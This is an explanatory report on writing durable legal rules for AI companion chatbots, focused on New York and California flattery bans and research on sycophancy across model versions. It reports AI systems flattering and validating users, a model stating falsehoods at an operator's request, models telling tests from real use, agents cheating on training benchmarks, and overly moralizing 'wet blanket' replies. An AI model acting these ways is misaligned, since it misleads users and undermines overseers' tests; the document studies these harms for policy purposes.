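# Writing behavioral requirements for AI that stay valid as models change

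## Behavioral requirements, model versions and how a rule goes stale

A behavioral requirement is a binding rule about what an AI system may or must do when it interacts with people. For example, a rule might forbid a chatbot to claim to be human or require it to refer a suicidal user to a crisis line. In the United States, such rules have come mostly from state legislatures and mostly concern companion chatbots, which are conversational AI systems that can sustain a social relationship with a user (each law draws the boundary differently). MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) names eleven states with such laws by the middle of 2026. All of those laws require reminders that the user is talking to software and a protocol for users who express thoughts of suicide. New York went further with a law, signed by Governor Kathy Hochul on October 28, 2026, that prohibits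 a dozen "unsafe AI companion features", including flattery, when the user is under 18 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

A statute may stay in force for decades, but the models behind chatbots last a year or two, and some last only months. A rule that describes what today's models do may therefore still be in force after every model its drafters had seen is gone. A rule is stale when it is still in force but no longer identifies the conduct or harm its drafters had in mind.

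### Who has to comply

A chatbot often involves two companies, a developer that trains the model and an operator that offers the product to users. Many operators pay to use a developer's model through an API, a connection that lets one company's software send requests to another's. OpenAI is both developer and operator for ChatGPT, but it is only the developer when a tutoring company builds a homework helper on an OpenAI model.

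New York's law binds the operator. The enacted text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), defines an operator as any business or person who provides the chatbot to a user, and it leaves enforcement to the attorney general, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. The first print of the bill, which the New York State Senate published in January, had defined developers and operators separately and let injured users sue either. California took the same line as New York's final text: its SB 1119, which 

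California's SB 1119, which GovBuddy reproduces in full (*SB 1119*, 2026), applies to whoever makes a companion chatbot available to a user in the state. An earlier law, SB 243, has a similar scope, and the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims advises companies that deploy another firm's chatbot to revisit their vendor contracts.

The operator is thus responsible for a model it does not control. The developer decides when to retire a version, and the operator's requests to it fail after that date. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice in *Model deprecations*. OpenAI promises six months for its general models and three months for specialized variants, unless safety or compliance concerns call for less notice.

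Some operators have fine-tuned the model they rent, which means training it further on their own examples. OpenAI shuts down a fine-tuned model on the same day as the model it was built on. An operator that had trained the flattery out of its copy would lose that work and have to get the same result from the successor. It may not be able to do this by fine-tuning, because OpenAI's existing self-serve customers can't start new fine-tuning jobs from January 6, 2027, five days after New York's law takes effect.

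### Model versions and the products around them

A model version is one fixed set of trained weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds to a given input. The product that users meet also includes instructions, filters, memory and an interface. A product can change models while the old weights remain in use elsewhere, as with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Tech Digest's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o and other older ChatGPT models in February 2026* (2026) reported that OpenAI would remove the model from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026 but keep it in the API. OpenAI's shutdown date for GPT-4o in the API is January 14, 2027, so other products can use the same weights for eleven months after ChatGPT drops them.

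Behavior can also change while the weights stay the same. Operators write standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message, and adding one line that asks for warmth and encouragement can make the model give more praise. Developers now encourage operators to control behavior this way. The newest version of Anthropic's API no longer includes temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's word choice is, and Anthropic recommends using written instructions instead.

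Filters are updated on their own schedules. endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models*, a volunteer-maintained list, shows that OpenAI shut down its older text-moderation models in October 2025 and pointed customers to a newer one. After an operator made that switch, a chatbot could start blocking different messages even though the model writing them had not changed.

Legislators have noticed that memory can pose a risk. SB 1119 allows a chatbot to carry earlier conversations into later ones by default for users aged 16 and 17 only if the operator has controls against "degradation of the operator's child safety measures". It suggests a limit on long exchanges as one such control. The provision makes sense only if the same model can become less safe as remembered conversation accumulates. A behavioral requirement is met or violated by a product on a given date, so knowing which model the product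 uses is not enough to tell whether it complies.

### How fast models turn over

When New York's bill appeared on January 27, 2026, OpenAI's newest general model was GPT-5.2. Before the governor signed the bill nine months later, OpenAI had released models numbered 5.3, 5.4, 5.5, 5.6, 6 and 6.1, according to endoflife.date. GPT-6.2 followed on November 17. Three of those models came out after legislators had finished with the wording. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* covered the Assembly's June 5 vote, and the governor signed the bill almost five months later. One model, GPT-5.3 Chat, was released and retired while the bill was pending.

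Anthropic's own list shows that nine versions of Claude were available on the day the bill appeared. Anthropic has since retired seven of them, most recently on November 30. It will retire an eighth, Claude Opus 4.5, on January 22, 2027, three weeks after the law takes effect. The company says in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that it retires old models because keeping them available is costly and complex.

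The table below lists some of these lifetimes alongside three bills. The California bills' introduction dates come from FastDemocracy's *SB 1119* (2026) and LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB243*, and SB 243's effective date comes from Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. Each Claude model's lifetime starts on the date Anthropic puts in the version's name.

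| Bill or model | Introduced or released | Operative or shut down | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | January 30, 2025 | January 1, 2026 (core duties) | 11 |
| New York S9051-B | January 27, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | 11 |
| California SB 1119 | February 17, 2026 | July 1, 2027 (main duties) | 16 |
| GPT-5.3 Chat | March 3, 2026 | August 10, 2026 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 5, 2025 | August 5, 2026 | 12 |
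| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | November 30, 2026 | 14 |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | December 11, 2026 | 16 |
| GPT-4o (API) | May 13, 2024 | January 14, 2027 | 32 |

These bills are quick by ordinary standards, but they still take about as long as a model version stays in use. A version that prompts a bill will often be retired or close to retirement by the time anyone has to comply with the law. Some versions, such as GPT-5.2, are still available with no shutdown date, so a new rule has to fit both old and new versions.

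Replacing a model does not by itself make a rule stale, though. If the new model flatters users as much as its predecessor did, a rule against flattery is still just as useful. Both companies describe newer models as safer and more capable, and both tell customers to test a replacement before switching. That advice is based on the expectation that behavior will differ, but it doesn't specify which behaviors will change or in which direction.

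Legal scholars described this mismatch well before companion chatbots, usually calling it the pacing problem. In *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, Dickinson and Frazier (2025) define it as technology outpacing policymakers' capacity to write rules in response. They conclude that legislatures should mostly hold back because statutes are "sticky", meaning that businesses reorganize around them and inertia keeps even bad ones in force. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) adds that agencies face so many procedural hurdles that they avoid updating their rules, which is known as ossification.

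In *Rights, Regulation, and the Technological Revolution*, the British legal scholar Roger Brownsword treats "connection" between rule and technology as a regulatory problem of its own, alongside effectiveness, legitimacy and compliance. In *Regulatory connection I*, Brownsword and Goodwin (2012) ask how regulators get connected to a fast-moving technology and how they stay connected. Their next chapter, *Regulatory connection II* (2012), covers regulatory disconnection, which occurs when a rule remains in force after the technology has changed so much that the rule no longer fits it.

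Disconnection is the more useful idea for behavioral requirements because it does not depend on how slowly the legislature worked. A law passed overnight could disconnect within a year, and one that passed slowly could stay connected if its wording refers to something that does not change. Disconnection is also a problem for the advice to wait. Legislators may learn which harms are real by waiting, but the release calendars give no sign that the industry will be moving more slowly if a bill is introduced in 2028.

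### Target, precision and technology

Arguments about which rules last tend to conflate what a rule targets (a behavior, a harm or a procedure), how precise it is, and whether it mentions a technology. These three properties vary independently, as these invented rules show.

| Target | Precision | Names a technology? | Invented rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior | Precise | Yes | A language model shall not begin a reply to a minor with a compliment. |
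| Behavior | General | Yes | A language model shall not flatter a minor. |
| Behavior | Precise | No | No service that converses with a child shall tell the child to keep the conversation secret. |
| Harm | Precise | No | No service shall cause a child to lose more than $50 a month through purchases made in conversation. |
| Harm | General | No | A business shall take reasonable care that its service does not cause a child serious psychological harm. |
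| Procedure | Precise | Yes | Before opening a chatbot to minors, an operator shall set the model's temperature to 0.3 or lower. |
| Procedure | General | No | Before offering a service to children, a business shall assess the risks to them and reduce those it finds. |

The first three rows are named-behavior rules, which each prohibit a specific kind of output. The rules about harm are outcome-based because they let the company choose how to avoid the harm, and the rules about procedure are process-based.

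The secrecy rule names a specific behavior, yet it would apply to a chatbot of any design, and even to a human on a helpline. People who call named-behavior rules brittle are usually thinking of the compliment rule at the top. Outcome-based rules are usually praised for their flexibility by people who have the "reasonable care" rule in mind, but a rule against a harm can also include a fixed number, as the $50 rule does. If that rule ages badly, the cause will be inflation rather than AI.

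New York's clause on flattery belongs in the second row. It targets a behavior, leaves the key word undefined, and applies to generative AI systems with a natural language interface. An argument against precise rules therefore doesn't apply to it, though an argument against naming technologies may. Statutes also combine rows. SB 1119 requires a risk assessment, defines the harms it must cover, and lists particular outputs that operators must take reasonable measures to prevent.

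### Five ways to go stale

The mildest failure is that the behavior disappears. If newer models stop opening their replies with compliments, the compliment rule has nothing left to prohibit. Keeping it does little harm, and it may even be the reason the models stopped, since compliance alone doesn't show whether a rule is obsolete or working. Removing it would also risk the behavior returning in future versions.

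A more serious problem arises when a behavior changes form and the rule's wording no longer covers it. A new model version might drop the compliment but endorse whatever plan the child proposes, or leave out the objection that a frank adviser would raise. The child is still falsely reassured, and the operator can truthfully report full compliance. This can happen without bad faith, because a developer that trains against the listed phrase may get a model that stops using it but keeps the underlying tendency.

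Wording can also be too broad and prohibit harmless conduct. The first print of New York's bill classed a chatbot's use of personal pronouns for itself, including "I", "my" and "me", as an unsafe feature, so even the reply "I don't know" would have been unlawful. The enacted law omits this clause, but Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told Levy that several remaining categories are broad or undefined, which leaves open "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins."

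A law that is too broad when enacted is badly drafted, and it goes stale when products change and its wording covers new harmless conduct. New York's law prohibits the use of information about a minor's health that the chatbot acquired more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. That may suit a companion chatbot that exploits what a teenager confides in it. Read literally, it also covers a general assistant that remembers a 15-year-old's peanut allergy when suggesting a recipe, and such cases will increase as memory becomes more common in ordinary assistants. California's definition of persistent memory excludes information necessary for the child's safety, so remembering the allergy would probably be allowed there.

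A rule can also go stale when it relies on a fixed number or definition that later developments make outdated. Dickinson and Frazier give the example of compute thresholds, which two bills, California's SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act, used to single out the very largest models by the amount of computation used in training. They argue that many more models than the drafters intended have passed the threshold or soon will. They also doubt that compute was ever a reliable proxy for harm, but that flaw would have existed from the start rather than developing as the field grew.

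The invented temperature rule would have gone stale even sooner. Claude models from 4.7 onward return an error if an operator sets the temperature to anything but the default, so an operator using one could not obey the rule. Definitions can go stale too. According to MultiState, the state laws generally define a companion chatbot as one that simulates an ongoing relationship, remembers earlier conversations and keeps talking about the user's personal life, and several cover only those that also ask personal questions unprompted. As more assistants gain memory, it will become less useful for distinguishing companions from other assistants. In the states with the added test, the law may not cover a companion that waits for the user to raise personal matters.

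In the remaining failure, the rule's text still applies but its test no longer measures the behavior. A law against flattering minors might count a model as compliant if it scores 95 percent on a published set of 500 conversations. Developers can train on those conversations and raise their models' scores without changing how the models behave elsewhere. The California legislature seems to have partly anticipated this problem, since an operator that evaluates its chatbot only with public benchmarks must justify in writing why it ran no other evaluations.

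Testing tools expire as well. OpenAI has made its evaluation dashboard read-only and plans to shut it down on November 30, 2026. Any test that uses one model to grade another changes when the grader is retired. Retirement also makes comparison over time harder because, as Anthropic acknowledges, researchers lose access to the old models. A regulator who wants to know whether this year's Claude flatters less than the version it replaced may find that the older one is no longer available. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights, so someone could still run the comparison, but only with the company's help.

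## Sycophancy: whether it is one behavior and whether it persists across models

How well a rule against flattery holds up as models change depends on whether newer models still flatter users and whether flattery is separate from the other ways a chatbot can please them. Researchers use "sycophancy" to cover all of these behaviors, defining it as a model's tendency to agree with, validate or praise a user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant. Anthropic defines it more loosely as telling someone what they want to hear. At least five behaviors fit these definitions, and evidence about one doesn't always apply to the others.

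### Five behaviors under one word

A model may give up a correct answer under pressure. For example, it may name Jupiter as the largest planet, then apologize and switch to Saturn when the user objects. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an experiment in which asking only "are you sure?" flipped an average of 46 percent of answers across ten models and seven tasks. Some flips are reasonable, though. *BASIL* (2025) points out that a new answer may be a rational update if the user supplied a real argument. Counting only switches from right to wrong avoids this problem, but it requires questions with known answers.

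A model may also echo a user's opinions on questions that have no agreed answer. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) credits the early work on this to Perez and colleagues, who generated test questions automatically and found that larger models more often repeated the answer a user preferred.

Praising poor work is closest to what people usually mean by flattery. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes a user who wanted Claude to validate their writing and then estimate their intelligence from it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flattered the user excessively. Claude Mythos Preview, a newer model, declined on the grounds that it had too little information to judge.

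Models can also be sycophantic by endorsing bad conduct. The Decoder describes a case in which someone hung their trash on a tree in a park without bins and asked whether that was okay. The top-voted human reply on Reddit explained that visitors are meant to take their trash home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said the lack of bins was unfortunate. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, call this social sycophancy and note that it can occur even when the model rejects what the user literally said. For example, if a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies "You did what's right for you", the reply contradicts the user's statement but still validates their conduct.

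The most dangerous form is reinforcing a delusion, for example by confirming over hours or days that the user has made a great discovery. This form is also hard to test: Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists very long exchanges among the blind spots of its automated audit, because a model may need many turns before it goes wrong. Short tests probably understate the other forms as well. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports that all three models it covers were more sycophantic when a user gave a wrong opinion over several rounds than in just one.

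Some evidence suggests that these behaviors are also separate inside the model. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's internal activity during sycophantic agreement, sycophantic praise and genuine agreement. Each had its own "direction", a consistent pattern of change across the numbers the model computes as it writes. The researchers could strengthen or weaken one behavior by adding or subtracting its direction, without affecting the other two.

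*Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) defined three modes of sycophancy and tested them in 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier given only the model's text identified the mode 57.8 percent of the time, while the model's internal activity separated the modes perfectly from the fourteenth layer onward. The same flattering reply can therefore have different causes, and a fix for one may leave the others in place.

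Training a model to stop praising people might therefore not change how much it agrees with them. This is uncertain because these researchers used tools that act directly on the model's internals, and ordinary training is less precise. When Anthropic added training on relationship advice, for example, sycophancy also fell in other kinds of personal advice.

### How training on approval rewards agreement

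A developer starts with a base model trained to predict text and fine-tunes it on examples of good replies, then applies reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to a prompt, a reward signal scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists what goes into the score, including whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

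That score reflects human approval. People can't rate every reply, so developers have them compare pairs of replies, then train a second model, called a preference model, to predict which reply a person would pick. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analyzed such comparisons in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* and found that people were more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's views. Both people and preference models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic reply over a correct one, and optimizing replies against preference models sometimes made them less truthful.

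A small bias among raters may be enough to make a model sycophantic. Suppose raters pick the more agreeable of two equally good replies 55 times in 100. A preference model trained on their choices will score agreeable replies slightly higher, and reinforcement learning will keep pushing the language model toward higher-scoring replies. After many rounds, the language model may agree almost every time, although no rater asked for that.

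The same pressure could produce all five behaviors. A user who is wrong about a fact likes the model that gives in, an author likes praise, and a person in a quarrel likes the reply that takes their side. With delusions, each reply can be slightly too supportive without looking bad, and a rater who sees one reply at a time can't tell where the conversation is heading.

Preference data may not fully explain sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* also examines what a model knows about the person it is talking to, and *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), whose title states its position, tests for caving, opinion-echoing and social sycophancy across the stages of training. Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be helpful and empathetic contributes, since people asking for advice usually tell only one side of the story. If several stages of training contribute, better preference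 data alone won't remove the behavior.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT with a new one under the same name. The update combined several changes, including fresher data and new ways of using memory and user feedback. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

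Besides complimenting users, the new version validated doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, according to OpenAI. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the episode, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in a live comparison (an A/B test) seemed to like it. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but their testing did not explicitly cover sycophancy.

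OpenAI had no launch evaluation for sycophancy, even though its published rules for model behavior already discouraged sycophancy. It chose to rely on the good metrics despite the testers' unease.

By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear. Late that night, OpenAI changed the product's standing instructions, which removed much of the sycophancy. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes the company's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

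The A/B test was unlikely to catch the fault because it measured whether users liked the model, and OpenAI had just used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the model to be liked. OpenAI later promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and to treat behavioral problems as grounds for blocking a release.

### What agreement does to users

A rule against sycophancy is worth keeping up to date only if the behavior harms someone. In a study published in *Science* in March 2026, Cheng and colleagues first compared 11 models with people on three sets of material. On 3,027 open-ended requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39 percent of the time, and the models' rate was 48 percent higher. The second set was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where posters ask whether they behaved badly, limited to posts where the community had answered yes. The models sided with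 the poster in 51 percent of these cases. On 6,560 statements describing harmful acts, such as lying to a colleague or forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the act 47 percent of the time.

The study's best-known figure is that models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. It covers actions of every kind, including harmless ones, so it doesn't measure how often models endorse bad conduct. It also seems to be an average gap in percentage points rather than a relative increase, because it nearly equals the mean of the three results and a ratio can't be calculated against the Reddit community's rate of zero.

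The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the first two (804 and 801 people), participants imagined being the person in the wrong in a dispute and read a reply that either affirmed or criticized their actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. Sycophantic replies raised participants' sense of being in the right by about 62, 43 and 25 percent in the three experiments and lowered their willingness to make amends by about 28, 21 and 10 percent. Participants nonetheless rated those replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality.

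A warm, humanlike style made no significant difference to these judgments, so a rule aimed at a chatbot's tone would probably miss the harm. Whether participants thought the reply came from a person or an AI also made no significant difference. This gives little reason to expect that state laws requiring chatbots to remind users they are talking to an AI will reduce the harm from sycophancy.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, argue that agreement can mislead even a perfectly rational person. Their user has seen some data, *d₀*, and gives each hypothesis *h* a probability *p(h | d₀)*. The user tells a chatbot their current guess, *h\**, and receives a new example, *d₁*. Bayes' rule gives the updated belief:

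*p(h | d₀, d₁) ∝ p(d₁ | h) · p(h | d₀)*

If the chatbot draws its examples from the world, repeated updates lead the user toward the truth. A sycophantic chatbot instead draws them from *p(d | h\*)*, the distribution of examples one would expect if the user's guess *h\** were right. The user doesn't know this and updates as before. The updated belief, averaged over possible guesses and examples, equals the old one, so users as a group learn nothing. But each user sees one fitting example after another and becomes surer of a guess that may be wrong.

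To test this, Batista and Griffiths had 557 people try to discover a rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but many people guess something narrower, such as "increases by two". After each guess, GPT-5.1 supplied another sequence. When the sequences were random even numbers, 29.5 percent of participants found the rule. With the model's default behavior, 5.9 percent did, and participants' confidence rose about as much as when GPT-5.1 had instructions to confirm their guesses.

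Another group used a model told to praise participants and make them feel intelligent, and 11.8 percent of that group found the rule. Praise therefore doesn't explain the default model's poor result. The more likely cause is its choice of examples, which a ban on flattery might not change. The experiment provides weaker evidence on whether confirmation itself is harmful. The rule was found by 8.4 percent of participants whose chatbot was told to confirm their guesses and 14.1 percent of those whose chatbot was told to disconfirm them, but the difference was not statistically significant.

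Neither study shows that people would be better off without AI advice. Conlon and Schwardmann included a group that had no chatbot in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). They gave 1,500 people tasks drawn from a set of 30, such as investing money or forecasting stock prices, and asked which way each person was leaning. The ordinary chatbot then offered 63 percent more arguments for that leaning than against it. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after using it than those who decided alone. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82 percent had predicted the opposite.

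A chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic weakened this convergence but didn't push people further apart than they were with no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann think users learn real information from the advice and discount the flattery they have come to expect. So sycophancy makes advice worse, but the advice may still be better than none. Investment tasks are very different from quarrels and delusions, though, and the people Cheng and colleagues studied had a mean age of 38. It is unclear whether teenagers, whom New York's law protects, discount flattery in the same way.

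### What changed from version to version

Anthropic publishes comparisons between successive Claude models. wphillipmoore (2026) summarizes the results for Claude Opus 4.5, and later figures come from the guidance study and from Anthropic's system card (a developer's report on a model's tests) for Claude Sonnet 5. In *The Granularity Gap*, the independent researcher Keough (2026) tested eight variants of Google's Gemini with 350 prompts designed to draw out sycophancy and had another model score the replies from 1 (neutral) to 5 (sycophantic). Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 models from 17 companies.

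| Versions | Measure | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 to 4.5 | Simulated conversations over many turns | 70–85% lower | wphillipmoore |
| Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7 | Relationship advice | About half | Anthropic |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 5 | Pre-release assessment | "Markedly improved" | Anthropic |
| Gemini 2.0 to 2.5 | Adversarial prompts, no added instructions | Up 0.74 points | Keough |
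| Gemini 2.0 Flash to 3.0 Pro Preview | The same prompts, all conditions | 1.43 to 1.42 | Keough |
| 102 models | Support for the user's leaning in the first reply | No upward trend | Conlon and Schwardmann |

Claude shows the clearest declines, in more than one form of sycophancy. Opus 4.5 encouraged delusions far less often than its predecessor, according to wphillipmoore's summary. Anthropic also examined relationship advice, starting with about 38,000 real conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked for personal guidance. Claude was sycophantic in 9 percent of them overall, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality. The rate was 18 percent when users pushed back and 9 percent when they didn't.

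Anthropic then built training scenarios from the ways users had pushed back. It tested the new models by giving them real conversations in which an older Claude had already been sycophantic. This is a hard test because a model treats the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them. Opus 4.7 still halved the rate of sycophancy. The company cautions that it can't say how much of the drop came from the new training data, since much else changes between models. It also used a Claude model for the grading.

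Gemini looks different, because sycophancy rose sharply in the 2.5 generation and the best 3.0 model only returned to the level of 2.0 Flash. Demands for praise were the most persistent weakness, with an average score of 3.27, compared with 1.72 for requests to help with something unethical. The correlation between sycophantic and untruthful replies also rose with each generation, from 0.30 to 0.41 to 0.50. These numbers need some caution because Keough's judge, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, was also the model with the lowest score, and three of the five people who checked its grading were members of Keough's family.

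Keough's most useful result for operators is that a short standing instruction to put truth ahead of agreement lowered the average score from 2.21 to 1.16, a bigger change than the one between Gemini generations. On demands for praise, the score fell from 3.27 to 1.28. Even operators who can't choose when the developer replaces a model can choose to include this instruction, though they could also remove it by accident.

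By September 2026, Anthropic had run Claude Mythos 5.1 through about 4,100 simulated sessions and found slightly more misaligned behavior overall than in Claude Opus 5, though less than in Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1 was also less honest under pressure than other recent versions, complying more often when an operator's instructions called for a false statement that seemed fairly harmless. Because the model deferred to the operator rather than the user, this behavior falls outside most definitions of sycophancy, but it is a related failure in a newer and more capable model.

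### Whether the tests agree, and the risk of overcorrection

These results come from different tests, and there is little reason to assume the tests would rank the same models in the same order. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identifies five core ways of measuring sycophancy and notes that current research doesn't check whether people perceive the replies as sycophantic. Even a single kind of test can give unstable results. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* audits SycEval, a benchmark that varies the timing and strength of the user's objection at the same time, so a difference in scores could come from either. The paper also cites evidence that phrasing the user's view as a question instead of an assertion substantially changes the measured rate of sycophancy.

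Pass/fail grading can also miss sycophancy, because a model can decline a request and still flatter the person who made it. Keough's judge recorded whether each model refused or complied, and this verdict explained only 29 percent of the variation in the same judge's sycophancy scores.

Few of these tests would detect a model that disagrees with users too much. Keough's prompts were all designed to elicit sycophancy, so a model that contradicted everyone would have done well. Such a model would also do well on Reddit posts whose authors were in the wrong. *Don't Blame The Preferences* describes a better version of the Reddit test, which presents some disputes from both sides and counts a model as sycophantic if it absolves both parties. However, a model that blames both parties still passes.

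Anthropic checked Claude Sonnet 5 for overcorrection. Sycophancy fell markedly, but overly discouraging, dismissive or moralizing responses, which the company calls "wet blanket" responses, increased slightly. This shows that a developer can improve its sycophancy score while some users get worse answers, and that result would count as an improvement under a requirement that measures only agreement. However, this is one comparison in one model family, and it doesn't prove that the drop in sycophancy caused the increase in "wet blanket" responses.

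### Training against the tests

Developers can reduce behaviors they can measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods to reduce ten failures in small open models. The sycophancy experiments used Qwen3.5-2B. Each attempt got about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and the researchers rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities. Nearly all the sycophancy methods trained the model on non-sycophantic answers it had written itself.

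The best method for each of the ten failures also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to larger models. These methods beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on every failure the researchers had addressed, although the researchers had no chance to refine their ideas. Sycophancy improved only partially. In comparison runs with the full setup, the agents closed 23 and 29 percent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score.

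The study defines sycophancy as abandoning the truth to agree with a user's stated belief. That is the easiest of the five behaviors to score, and success with it is little evidence of success with excessive praise or the reinforcement of delusions. Chen and colleagues also found that training against a single benchmark did not improve behavior generally, so they gave the agents three to five benchmarks for each failure.

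Another experiment let agents look for more unusual methods. On sycophancy, the winning method matched or beat the usual kind on the benchmarks but did worse in simulated conversations, so the ranking of the two methods depended on the test.

The researchers flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts as cheating, including ten that involved training data copying a benchmark's format. One agent planned to imitate a sycophancy test and defend the result as a "generic pressure pattern". None of the format-copying attempts reached the top three, but the researchers had hidden the test questions and reviewed the code, and a company training against a published test would face neither obstacle.

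### Which kind of staleness the evidence shows

Sycophancy persists, so a rule against it is still relevant. Even after years of work on the problem, Claude was sycophantic in a quarter of relationship conversations in the spring of 2026, and sycophancy has not declined steadily across the wider market.

The best-supported danger is that a test stops measuring sycophancy. Training against one benchmark failed to generalize even when the agents couldn't see its questions, and a model passed OpenAI's A/B test because users liked it. This problem may be worse with newer models. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5's internal activity largely distinguishes tests from real use, although this has had only modest effects on its behavior so far.

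There is less evidence that sycophancy changes form and escapes a rule's wording. Researchers can reduce a model's praise without changing its tendency to agree, and Batista and Griffiths found that an ordinary chatbot can make people overconfident without being instructed to praise them. But none of the comparisons between model versions found a model replacing one form with another. A law that prohibited only compliments would miss most of the harm Cheng and colleagues measured, even if models never changed after it passed.

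## Laws that name flattery or sycophancy

California's SB 1119 comes close to being such a law. It requires operators to take "reasonable measures" to stop a companion chatbot from "using excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context" with a child. New York's S9051-B goes further and prohibits features that "engage in flattery or sycophancy", without defining either word. China's measures on human-like AI services, in force since July 15, 2026, prohibit the services from excessively catering to users, which a chatbot can do without praising them.

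### What New York and California prohibit

The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) lists flattery fourth among twelve "unsafe AI companion features". A chatbot also may not suggest that it is human or has feelings, imply a personal or professional relationship with the user, or present anything as its own opinion. The list also covers unprompted questions about the user's emotions, sexually explicit material, encouragement to keep secrets or avoid professional help, and output that endorses, promotes or facilitates suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse. The attorney general can add features by regulation.

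An operator violates the law by providing a design feature that generates such output "at any point" in an interaction. That wording suggests that a single flattering reply is enough, and the law makes no exception for operators that tried to prevent it. On this strict reading, an operator whose chatbot was as sycophantic with teenagers as Claude was in Anthropic's guidance study would break the law every day. An operator could argue, however, that one stray compliment is an accident and not a "design feature".

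The prohibition also applies to adults unless the operator has established, by a permitted method, that they are not minors. Until the state's rules on age checks take effect, an adult's own statement of age is not enough. A 40-year-old who declines the check must therefore get the version without flattery.

Some narrow tools are exempt, including those offered solely for customer service or for "research or technical assistance", as long as they can't respond on other topics. A homework helper that discusses only schoolwork might qualify, but a general assistant that can also help with homework would not.

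California's law, called Adam's Law after a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025, lists fourteen outputs. According to the text GovBuddy reproduces, operators that admit children must take reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from:

- encouraging self-harm, drug or alcohol use, disordered eating, or serious harm to others
- trying to diagnose or treat the child, unless it is a regulated medical device
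- engaging in obscene or sexual abuse material with a child, or depicting anyone in it
- discouraging the child from taking breaks or from raising health and safety concerns with a suitable adult
- claiming to be human, conscious or capable of emotion
- expressing romantic interest, claiming a special understanding of the child, or encouraging reliance on it for emotional support
- asking for purchases to keep the relationship going, or showing advertising that breaks the law's other rules
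- praising or flattering the child out of proportion
- helping the child get around parental controls or hide their use

The two clauses on flattery compare as follows.

| | New York S9051-B | California SB 1119 |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct named | "Flattery or sycophancy" | "Excessive praise or flattery" |
| Limit on the words | None | "Disproportionate to the context" |
| Operator's duty | Not to provide the feature | To take reasonable measures against the output |
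| Users protected | Minors, and anyone whose age the operator has not checked | Under-18s, or all users if the operator does not check ages |
| Who can sue | The attorney general | Public prosecutors, and children who suffer actual harm |
| Largest civil penalty | $25,000 per violation | Per affected child, $5,000 for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one |

New York's law doesn't define what counts as one violation. If each flattering reply counts separately, a hundred replies could lead to $2.5 million in penalties. The attorney general can also seek refunds, the operator's profits from the violation, and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. In California, a child who sues over emotional harm must show serious emotional distress, so a student misled about an essay's quality would have no case, although a prosecutor might be able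 to bring one.

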